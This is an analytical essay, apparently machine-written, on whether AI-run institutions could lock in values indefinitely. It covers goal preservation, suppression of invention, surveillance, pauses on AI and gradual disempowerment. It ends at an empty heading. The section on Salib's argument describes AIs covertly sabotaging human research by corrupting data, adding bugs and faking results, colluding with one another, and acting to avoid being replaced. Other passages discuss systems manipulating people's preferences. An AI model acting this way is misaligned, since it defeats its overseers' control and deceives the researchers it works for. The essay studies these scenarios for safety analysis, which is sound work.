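Suppose a chess program could permanently set its own reward to the maximum, one unit per game. It currently gets one unit for each win, expects to win half its games, and counts each game 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it keeps this goal, it expects 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 units. A hedonistic program judges the future by the reward it would have after the change. That reward would give it 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units, so it makes the change. A realistic program judges the future by its current reward, which counts only wins. It expects to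 win fewer games after the change, because its altered self would have no reason to win, so it keeps its goal.

Many learning systems don't meet the conditions for this theorem. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the agent must use a model to evaluate the future by its current goals, must be able to predict how changing itself would affect its behaviour, and must not have goals that favour the change. Systems that learn from rewards without modelling the future fail the first condition, and Q-learning, a common method, fails the second. The theorem also covers only changes that an agent knowingly makes, so an agent's goals could still drift as it learned, even if it refused every deliberate change to them.

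Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require even a clear-sighted agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The usual argument for goal preservation relies on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the old goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

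In the LessWrong thread *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, where Southan defended the paper, a commenter replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. On the paper's view, she isn't irrational if she doesn't press it, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The commenter thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps the goal.

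Southan and colleagues had anticipated this "delay objection". They answer that giving up a goal is a special case, because the agent can fail to achieve the goal only after it has stopped having it. The commenter replies that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, no matter when the failure comes. This seems right for someone who wants the wall to be blue in two days' time, whatever she wants by then. It is less convincing for an agent that cares only about satisfying whichever goals it has at each moment. Such an agent resembles the hedonistic one in the table.

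Southan says in the LessWrong thread that the paper makes a narrow claim. It doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and he finds it plausible that some would have other reasons to keep them. The timing problem is therefore only a small problem for the plan of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, because their institution could design its AGIs to judge the future by their present goals and then check that they did. The timing problem gives more reason to doubt that an AI would keep its goals if nobody had designed it to.

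### Fixing values or fixing a way to revise them

The realistic agent's stability is a drawback for an institution that wants to keep learning. Suppose developers give an AGI a provisional goal, such as protecting farmland, and plan to replace it as the AGI learns more about what people value. A realistic agent would judge this plan by its provisional goal. Since a new goal might leave less farmland protected, the agent would prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The developers could try to avoid it by giving the AGI the goal of carrying out whatever a citizens' assembly decides. The AGI could then change its mind about what the assembly wanted without changing its goal.

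An institution could be stable in this way while its policies kept changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this partial stability could be good if the institution endorses the remaining sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill makes a similar suggestion in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, using the US Constitutional Convention as an analogy. The aim would be to lock in a way of deliberating that leaves room for experiments, rather than a particular outcome.

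A lasting procedure, such as majority voting, needs much the same protection as a lasting set of values. Someone must store it, build systems that follow it and keep those systems from drifting, or the next government could abolish the vote. The founders must also decide who may vote and whether a majority can end majority rule, and these choices could greatly affect what happens later. Allowing a majority to end it would mean that one bad election could turn an open procedure into a fixed outcome, while forbidding this would bind later generations to a rule they may come to reject.

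An institution that had fixed only a procedure for revising its views would also need different checks. A fresh copy of the original system is good at detecting departures from the founders' views, but those departures can include moral progress. If legislators in 1750 had preserved their values this way, their fresh copies would probably have flagged any successor that came to oppose slavery. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their methods can suppress changes that come from reflection along with the changes that most institutions would want to avoid. The institution would have to check how a successor had reached its new view, and whether it would have reached the same view if it had heard the arguments in a different order.

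Reflection might also reduce the number of different sets of values that could last. Finnveden and colleagues note that if some form of moral realism is true, institutions that keep investigating moral questions might all end up behaving similarly, whatever values they started with. Their claim that an institution could stabilise many different sets of values would then apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some of those questions. An institution determined to keep its founders' values for a million years might therefore have to forbid inquiry into whether those values were right.

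## Whether such a system could stop technological change

An institution could preserve its founders' goals perfectly and still lose power because of an invention that it had not foreseen. According to the scenario's fourth premise, the system could block or absorb such inventions. It might deal with new technology in four ways:

- Banning: the system forbids particular inventions, such as biological weapons, and leaves other research alone.
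- Steering: the system influences the order in which inventions arrive, for example by funding vaccines before research that could make viruses deadlier.
- Halting: the system stops invention altogether.
- Reaching maturity: the system lets invention continue until all major technologies exist and no new one can upset it.

Only halting research would suppress technological change completely. Banning particular inventions or steering research leaves most research running, and a society reaches technological maturity by inventing everything that can be invented. The premise doesn't require a halt, since a system could also last by banning every invention that threatened it, or by surviving until there were no more threatening inventions to be made.

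*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom points out that this can help even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because a defence is most useful if it exists before the weapon does.

At technological maturity, no new invention could threaten the system, so nobody would need to forbid invention. MacAskill expects disruption to decline before then, because discoveries become rarer as people explore more of what is possible. Maturity might also let rivals coexist indefinitely. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them, but if defence had the advantage once every possible weapon had been invented, no new one could overcome it.

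A system that relied on technological maturity would first have to survive every invention made before that point. It would also have trouble detecting maturity, since a long period without discoveries might only mean that researchers were stuck. And maturity may be impossible; the physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that knowledge can grow without limit.

### Why a system might fear inventions

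Inventions can change a society in ways their inventors never intended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of agriculture, which led larger groups to live close together. This favoured more hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. A ruler who approved farming because it produced more food would have missed its political effects.

New technology can also raise questions that a system's original values don't settle, such as whether copies of a software mind may each vote. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that purely technological progress would cause much value drift. Only an institution determined to avoid all such questions would have to halt technology for this reason.

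Inventions also pose less of a threat to a very powerful system. Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that a new technology would let a powerless faction overthrow a dominant institution. A system strong enough to halt invention everywhere might therefore have little reason to do so, and a weaker system that had good reason might be unable to. Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity. A world that runs on one centralised system might be vulnerable to a hack that would do only local damage in a more divided world, which would give even a dominant institution a reason to restrict some research.

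### Watching researchers and controlling materials

The most direct way to enforce a ban is to watch everyone who might break it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme version in which each person has their own loyal AGI watching them all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably did at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, one constant watcher would cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual economic output.

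Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. The cost of surveillance would fall to about $19 trillion after two decades at the slowest of these rates, or to about $2.3 trillion after one decade at the fastest. Progress in chips may slow as they approach physical limits, but a government could also save money by watching only people with the relevant skills and equipment.

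Monitoring could also fail because an AI may not recognise what a much more capable AI is doing. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the institution might have to prohibit any AI more capable than its own.

Controlling materials is easier when an invention depends on something rare. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. This works less well when the ingredients are common or the invention isn't a physical object. Inspectors who search laboratories would not find a new method of organising a strike, for example. Bostrom counts scientific ideas, ways of organising people and even ideologies as technology, so he thinks a complete halt would require almost all inventive activity in the world to stop, which he considers unrealistic.

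### Societies that stop having new ideas

A system would need far fewer inspectors if hardly anyone had new ideas. In *The Evolution of Culture*, an essay written in 1994, Deutsch (2023) argues that most long-lived societies have been like this. In what he calls a static society, people can expect to die under much the same morals, technology and economic arrangements as they were born under, even if they live through wars, plagues and changes of king.

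Deutsch explains this with memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that affect behaviour and can pass from one person to another. To survive for generations, a meme must lead people to pass it on, and the recipients must choose to act on it rather than on a variant. Rational memes survive because they are useful, so people still want them after criticising them. Anti-rational memes survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticise them. For example, a religion may teach children to feel guilt and fear if they neglect a ritual. As adults, they may continue the ritual after losing their faith, and teach it to their own children.

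Static societies also have inquisitors and secret police, but Deutsch calls their work a "mopping-up operation". Once someone has thought of an easier way to grow food, keeping the idea from spreading is difficult and expensive. A static society therefore has to prevent people from having such ideas, which it does mainly by disabling their creativity in childhood. Deutsch believes that making children do things against their will has this effect, though he says his argument doesn't depend on how it happens.

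Even simple facts can be dangerous to such a society if people understand them. Someone who knows that a fruit is poisonous may save lives by warning others, but may also use the fruit to kill an enemy. Others may discover that small doses are pleasant or cure an illness, and each new use changes the society a little. A taboo against eating the fruit protects people without giving them a reason to investigate it.

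On this account, a society can exploit human psychology even if no one in it understands that psychology. Many versions of a ritual or a frightening story compete, and the ones that best exploit people's weaknesses survive. So a version of the scenario's second premise can hold without a ruler or an explicit model of the mind. But a culture that learns by trial and error over generations cannot foresee an invention. Deutsch thinks anti-rational memes are at a disadvantage once a society starts to change, because they evolve too slowly to adapt to new conditions.

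Deutsch's argument is weakest where he infers a lack of creativity from a lack of progress. He reasons that people always want to suffer less and would tell their friends about any improvement, so if nothing improved, nobody can have thought of an improvement. But in a small community without writing, an invention can be lost when its inventor dies, and a farmer close to starvation may refuse to risk a harvest on new seed. The historian Kevin Jon Fernlund, quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*, suggests that conservatism was reasonable before science because people had no way to test whether a new idea was true or useful. If these explanations are right, static societies are weak evidence that a modern state could disable its citizens' creativity.

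Deutsch also holds that suppressing creativity makes a society more vulnerable to the outside forces that eventually destroy it. People who cannot think of better tools will also struggle to think of a response to a new disease or an invading army. A state that relied on advanced surveillance would still need creative engineers to maintain and defend its systems. It could give this work to AI, but would then have to prevent the AI from inventing anything dangerous.

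### Guns, printing and the atomic bomb

Two well-known stories suggest that governments have suppressed major technologies for centuries, but historians have challenged both.

The first concerns Japan. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the account that the Japanese adopted firearms after Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, used them on a large scale in their civil wars, and then almost gave them up under the Tokugawa shoguns. Finnveden and colleagues cite a similar account by Jared Diamond. The historian David Howell disputes it in "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009), showing that farmers kept guns, often with official permission, to protect their crops from wild animals. The shoguns regulated guns, but they also governed a country that was mostly at peace for more than two centuries and had little need for better ones. This looks more like steering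 a technology than suppressing it, and it lasted only until the American fleet arrived in 1853.

The second story concerns Ottoman bans on printing. In "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the evidence for these bans is poor and comes largely from later European writers. The sultans Bayezid II and Selim I are said to have banned printing in 1485 and 1515, on pain of death, and so kept it out of their empire until the eighteenth century. But Jewish refugees from Spain were printing books in Istanbul by the 1490s. In 1727, the sultan allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to print in Ottoman Turkish, though not on religious subjects, and his press issued only seventeen works before it closed in the 1740s. Demand for printed books may have been low in a society with many skilled scribes, in which case censorship had little to do with the slow spread of printing.

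Guns and printing were also existing technologies that these governments could adopt or restrict. Nuclear physics is a better test of whether people can hold back a new discovery. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. Bostrom points out that Szilard would have struggled to convince them without explaining the danger, but explaining it would have spread the idea further. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results in 1939 anyway.

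Secrecy during the Second World War was much stricter, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Its spies helped, but Bostrom cites an estimate that Soviet scientists would have needed only another year or two without them. The Americans could not keep the bomb from a determined rival for even five years. International agreements and the difficulty of making the fuel have since limited it to nine states, however.

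### One research centre or a hundred

A small chance of failing to suppress an invention at each research centre can make failure almost certain overall. Suppose the world has 100 independent research centres, each with a 0.1% chance per year of producing a forbidden invention. The chance that none does so in a century is 0.999^(100 × 100), or about 0.005%. With only one centre, the chance is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

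| Number of centres | Chance of no forbidden invention in 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 10 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 90% | 37% |

A system can improve these odds by closing centres or by catching inventions before they spread. If it left all 100 centres open but caught 99% of forbidden inventions in time, it would again have about a 90% chance of getting through the century. Both methods require access to every centre. If the system had perfect control of 90 centres but could not reach ten in a rival country, its chance would be only 37%.

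Real research centres aren't independent, because they read the same journals and may all be missing the same piece of knowledge. This makes it more likely that none of them succeeds than the calculation suggests. But once someone discovers the missing piece, several may succeed within a few years of each other, so the yearly risk can stay low for decades and then rise suddenly.

Stopping research at home doesn't protect a society from inventions made elsewhere. Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, but notes that European ships and weapons were catastrophic for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. A country that halts its research while its rivals continue may become easier to conquer. A lasting halt therefore requires either control of the world or an agreement that every capable rival keeps.

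### What a halt would cost

A global halt to research would solve the problem of rivals, but it would leave a society with only the defences it already had while the environment kept changing. Bacteria, for example, would continue to evolve resistance to existing antibiotics, and nobody would be allowed to develop new ones. Keeping people's living conditions the same may require some invention, so those conditions could worsen under a government that forbade all of it.

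The danger from natural disasters depends on when technological change stops. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, future technologies would probably allow people to detect and deflect asteroids very effectively, but a society that stopped too early would never develop them. Stopping after AGI would be less dangerous, because AI systems don't need crops and cannot catch human diseases. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

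A society would have to leave Earth to last for billions of years. Complex life is likely to die out one or two billion years from now as the sun changes, and the sun will probably consume the planet in seven or eight billion years. Space settlement needs considerable technological progress, so a society that stopped technological change before achieving it would limit its own lifespan. It could develop spacecraft first and stop afterwards, but it would then have to survive the other inventions that came with them.

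Bostrom counts a complete halt to technological change as an existential catastrophe in itself. Even if it is not one, it would still leave people facing the risks from disease and natural disasters.

### Policing the use of dangerous inventions

Some inventions might be dangerous enough to justify strict control even in a free society. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove these materials from every home, and just a few people who wanted to destroy cities could do enormous harm.

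His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no global body can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few people who would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. He generally uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

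Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing and much stronger global government. He thinks the first two have limited promise. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only about 5–10%.

This is because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. Devastating civilisation might take a thousand people using it, or only one. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between one and a million. Halving the number of destructive people then prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new number and the old one, which is a factor of two. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3 and the full range covers six factors of ten, the chance is about 0.3/6, or 5%. If the range covered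 three factors of ten, the chance would be about 10%.

This also limits what a system could achieve by shaping what people want. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. A system that changed the minds of 99% of them would still leave more than 80 willing to use it.

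Bostrom thinks that only constant worldwide surveillance, with police able to intervene immediately, would give general protection against a technology this destructive and easy to use. In some cases, the surveillance would have to exist before the invention. States would also need a way to stop one another from starting wars or causing environmental disasters that no single country could prevent.

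Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and global government. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an EA Forum essay critical of the hypothesis, stresses that Bostrom's case is conditional. The commenter quotes him as saying that the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and global government that is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

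This kind of policing could stop people from using a weapon while letting scientists continue their research. But a government that could stop any small group anywhere in the world could use the same power to suppress dissidents or unwelcome discoveries. The hypothesis therefore gives well-meaning people a reason to build much of what a self-perpetuating system would need.

### AI systems that hold back better AI

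A system run by AI might particularly want to suppress the invention of more capable AI. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI capable of improving itself would have the same reasons as humans to fear more capable AI.

He imagines an AI whose makers reward it for producing paper clips. During training, it earns most of its rewards by bending metal, and it comes to value bending metal for its own sake. If it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it would be wasting metal. It would also be better at acquiring metal, and might destroy the first AI to remove a competitor.

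The first AI could try to copy its own goals into the successor, but they would be spread across billions of parameters that it might not be able to interpret. It could make exact copies of itself, but if it wants to be the one bending as much metal as possible, every copy is a rival. Running on faster hardware would be safer, although it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. The AI also couldn't count on reversing a mistake because, as Salib points out in a shorter version of the paper, a successor with different values would want to keep them.

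Salib expects AIs to pause self-improvement if they learn to recognise that a more powerful successor could be dangerous before they learn to align one. He thinks this order is by far the most likely, since most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, but only a few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

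Competition might push AIs to improve anyway, as it does with human developers. But Salib suggests that AIs could cooperate more easily than people, because they might be able to show one another their code and there might be only a few of them. They might also hold back human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that lead to dead ends. Besides the danger from better AI, they would have reason to do this because people tend to stop running old models when better ones become available.

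If AI systems did most research, keeping them at human level could slow invention in every field. But the AIs would have a reason to resume improving AI once they had solved alignment, so unless alignment is impossible, Salib's argument supports a temporary ban rather than a permanent one. Covert sabotage would also have to work in every laboratory capable of building a better model, and the AIs would have the same chance of success as a government trying to control 100 research centres.

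By contrast, If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI could expect its goals to survive the improvement. If it could, it would gain from becoming more capable, and Salib would agree that the risk to it was small.

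Salib's prediction also applies only to AIs that pursue goals and can foresee how a successor might threaten them. It excludes AI tools that people use to improve other systems. Developers could use such tools to get past the plateau, and Salib warns that they could also create superhuman AI without AI's help.

### Whether a pause on AI could become permanent

People may also choose to restrict AI development themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and forbid research that brought superintelligence closer. It would also protect these limits by forbidding research that made them harder to verify. The restrictions are meant to last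 until AI development can proceed safely.

MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity", published the same year, suggests how a temporary arrangement could become permanent. He applies it to a world government rather than to a pause on AI. If the government can make itself very likely to survive for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on.

Suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving each of these periods. Its chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If its chance of surviving each decade instead stayed at 90%, its chance of lasting 1,270 years would be about one in 650,000. To last more than a million years, it would have to survive 17 of the doubling periods, and its chance of doing so would be only about 17%. If its chance of surviving each period were about 99%, this would rise to 84%.

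Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that societies may build central enforcement for international agreements, or change their governments to allow continuous vetting of important AI systems, simply to get through a period of rapid change. Once these arrangements exist, they argue, making them last much longer might take little extra effort. Officials who started with a ten-year pause might then have the means to extend it indefinitely, and they might lose jobs and powers if it ended.

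A pause might also have to become broader to remain effective. If researchers each year halved the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system, a rule that at first covered only clusters of 10,000 chips would have to cover clusters of about ten after a decade. Inspectors would have to check ordinary offices and perhaps homes, in addition to large data centres. Banning research into more efficient methods would slow this expansion, but the authorities would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips.

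There are also reasons to expect a pause to end. The United States and China would remain rivals, and either could withdraw if it thought the other was cheating or the danger had passed. A treaty could also be set to expire unless both countries renewed it every few years. These safeguards would be weaker if the agreement gradually became a single world government with its own police.

The enforcers of a real pause would also lack the technology that would do most to keep them in power. MacAskill and Finnveden et al. both expect extreme stability to come mainly from loyal AGI systems. A regime that had stopped AI before such systems existed would still depend on human inspectors, who retire, take bribes and change their minds. It would not have this weakness if it used AI itself while denying it to everyone else.

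## Whether the result would be a dystopia or a system that takes on human values

A system that kept its goals for thousands of years and controlled every dangerous invention might still be good to live under. An optimist could argue that it would have to be:

1. A system that lasts by understanding people must represent what they value.
2. Giving people what they value costs less than fighting them.
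3. Systems that avoid unnecessary costs last longer than systems that don't.
4. So the systems that last come to serve what people value.

Nobody seems to have defended this exact argument. The closest views are several hopes that *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects in order to criticise. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI does everything better, because the amount of AI will be limited. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate because humans set its goals. Robin Hanson thinks people could live on what they own if they and the AIs accepted the same laws. If any of these hopes is right, people could do well whatever the AI cares about, but none of them starts from the claim that understanding people leads a system to serve them.

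### Modelling values without adopting them

A system that predicts people must represent what they value, as step 1 of the argument claims, but it can use this knowledge against them. For example, a kidnapper who demands a ransom relies on knowing how much parents love their child, and the more accurately he models their love, the more money he can get.

The gap between modelling values and adopting them may be smaller in language models. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that these models learn by predicting human text, mostly written by people who expect their readers to share ordinary moral views. A model continuing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not add "OK". Heylighen also thinks that intelligence needs values to determine what is relevant. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, too many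 for any machine to compare before choosing one. He concludes that the "orthogonality thesis", that any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, doesn't apply to language models.

This is a good reason to expect a model to express conventional morality by default. But human text also records how propagandists and swindlers think, and a model that predicts it well has learned from them too. The argument about relevance shows only that an intelligent system needs some values, not necessarily good ones, since a secret policeman also uses his values to decide what to pay attention to.

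Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than the "inherent values" of living things, which evolved to keep themselves alive. He thinks models will still need guardrails against users with bad intentions. But a government that controls the training can remove the guardrails and retrain any model whose acquired preferences conflict with its aims.

### Changing wants instead of meeting them

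Step 2 compares serving people with fighting them, but a system could also change what they want. Suppose that over twenty years, meeting people's wants takes 100 units of resources per person, suppressing those wants by force takes 150, and changing them so that people accept what they already have takes 30. A system that needs only people's acquiescence will then change their wants. This avoids unnecessary use of resources, as step 3 requires, but serves nothing that people valued beforehand.

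A system that needs people's work might choose differently. People who pursue their own aims may be more inventive than people the system has made content, and both may work better than people who are afraid. The table uses assumed values of 190, 100 and 60 for the work of these three groups, respectively.

| What the system does | Cost per person | Value of each person's work | Balance while it needs the work | Balance once machines do the work |
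|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets their wants | 100 | 190 | +90 | −100 |
| Changes their wants | 30 | 100 | +70 | −30 |
| Suppresses them | 150 | 60 | −90 | −150 |

With these numbers, the optimist is right until machines take over the work. After that, changing what people want takes fewer resources than any other way of keeping them quiet. If people also could no longer threaten the system, it could ignore them and save even the 30.

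The result also depends on how long the changes last. In the experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect disappeared within months. If a system had to repeat the treatment four times in twenty years, it would pay 120, and meeting people's wants would again be cheaper. So the optimistic argument is stronger for a system that relies on today's methods of persuasion than for one that could choose what people want before they are born.

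Carroll and colleagues also argue that most AI systems in use will affect their users' preferences, whether or not the developers intend this. They think it is already fairly easy to influence people deliberately, but much harder to build a system that doesn't influence them in undesirable ways as a side effect.

Even a system that doesn't change what people want may serve the wrong wants. A man looking at his phone at midnight wants to keep scrolling, but he may also wish he preferred to sleep. A company that measures clicks will detect the scrolling but not the wish. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls such wishes "meta-preferences" and argues that researchers who study AI's influence on people need to take them into account.

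Heylighen sees a similar danger in chatbots. Developers select models that please users, so the models tend to agree with users, and some people with unrealistic beliefs have become paranoid or psychotic after a chatbot encouraged those beliefs. Such a chatbot can still succeed commercially, because people's considered judgements affect its survival only if they act on them, for example by deleting the app. Lasting systems that come to serve human wants may therefore serve mainly momentary ones.

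### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper, examines the change in the table's last column. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on their labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

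Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats have had a reason to educate their subjects and avoid provoking them too much. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. The governments of "rentier states", which get their income largely from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to become less responsive to its citizens in the same way. AI could also replace its police and soldiers.

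Wages pay for much of what people buy. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Without wages or large-scale redistribution, people would have much less say in what companies produce.

Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that it depends on people. Some customs and ideologies spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but those that ruined their communities usually disappeared too. An ideology that AI systems could create, spread and act on would not need healthy human communities to survive. Step 3 of the optimistic argument relies on the assumption that a system that harms people also harms itself, but this has been true of cultures because they needed human hosts.

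Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state can't be relied on to correct the economy, or a healthy culture to correct the state, because influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Correcting one system can also shift the burden to another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, but the government does not rely on them in return.

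This could happen without anyone plotting against humanity, even if each AI system follows its instructions. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity's loss of influence could become irreversible and might end in extinction.

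The process might begin while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but express values that people working without AI would not, important work could gradually come to reflect human values less, even while people still nominally do it.

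### How much bargaining power people would need

Mohseni turns a similar argument into a bargaining model. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Before the AI existed, humans had all of it. The AI makes the resources humans hold *s* times as productive, so humans need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before. If *s* is 5, that share is 20%.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans and would keep a fraction θ of its productivity if they stopped cooperating. If it pays them 20%, it can use the other 80% at full productivity. If it keeps everything, it produces θ times its maximum. So a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ is below 0.8 (assuming humans can do their part on a 20% share). At 0.9, the AI would pay humans at most 10%, half of what they need. They might still accept, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would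 get without a deal, and in that case they could lose land and energy to the AI.

Once θ reaches 1, the AI doesn't need humans. Humans can then secure their 20% only if they could destroy more than 20% of what the AI can produce. A threat to destroy 30 units of output is enough when the AI can produce 100, but not when it can produce 1,000.

The AI could also give humans a good share because it cared about them. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, and κ the amount of its own goal that it could achieve with all the resources. An AI that needed nobody and could impose any division would leave humans at least as well off as before only if

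α × *s*/e ≥ (1 − α) × κ

The left side is the value the AI places on giving humans slightly more when they have just enough, and the right side is what it gives up by doing so. With *s* = 5, α must be at least 84% when κ is 10 and 99.8% when κ is 1,000. Mohseni warns that such numbers depend on the units used to measure welfare. Whatever the units, the required weight approaches 100% as the AI becomes more capable. This assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, since an easily satisfied AI would leave plenty for everyone else.

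The model treats humanity as one party, which overstates the bargaining power of ordinary people, who would have to act together to withhold anything. It also assumes, without proof, that AI will eventually stop needing humans. If new kinds of work that only people could do kept appearing, people would keep some bargaining power.

### Replies to the disempowerment argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes in reply to the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that all humans would lose economic power. By default, humans would still own the companies and machines, and could have AI invest the profits for them. If AIs earned an income, governments could tax more than half of it. Humans would then remain the main buyers of culture, even if AI produced nearly all of it, and could favour culture that was good for them.

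The notes also raise the question of how the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were aligned with them. These leaders could ask their systems whether they were about to lose power, and the group would be small enough to agree on a remedy. On this view, gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few humans gain power over the rest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than one of those two outcomes.

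That would be little comfort to the optimist. If a few hundred people own the machines, everyone else has nothing that the system needs, and the last column of the table still applies to them. The reply also treats consumers' preferences as independent of the culture they consume, although, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, culture shapes what people want. And formal ownership can lose its meaning. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in the rates. (It took a civil war and a revolution to bring that about, so this isn't a case of power slipping away unnoticed.)

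*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* considers only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose their jobs or influence may strike, riot, vote for bans or smash machines, and a forecast that leaves out such conflict is probably wrong about what will happen. The objection is partly unfair, since *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance and argues that competition would defeat it. But competition doesn't always win. For example, countries have kept child labour illegal even though some employers would profit from it.

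Because the process would be slow, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that people could wait until they understood it better and then use AI to help them respond. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is less optimistic and identifies no good solution. Waiting is safe only if people can still act when they decide to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, a population could be rich and healthy and still be permanently disempowered.

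An AI or institution that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, as Matthew Barnett argued in 2024. This is a reason to worry less about deliberate cruelty, but it offers little reassurance if people and machines need the same land and electricity. Smith accepts that starving humans could be advantageous if the energy they use could produce more computing instead.

### Terror and contentment

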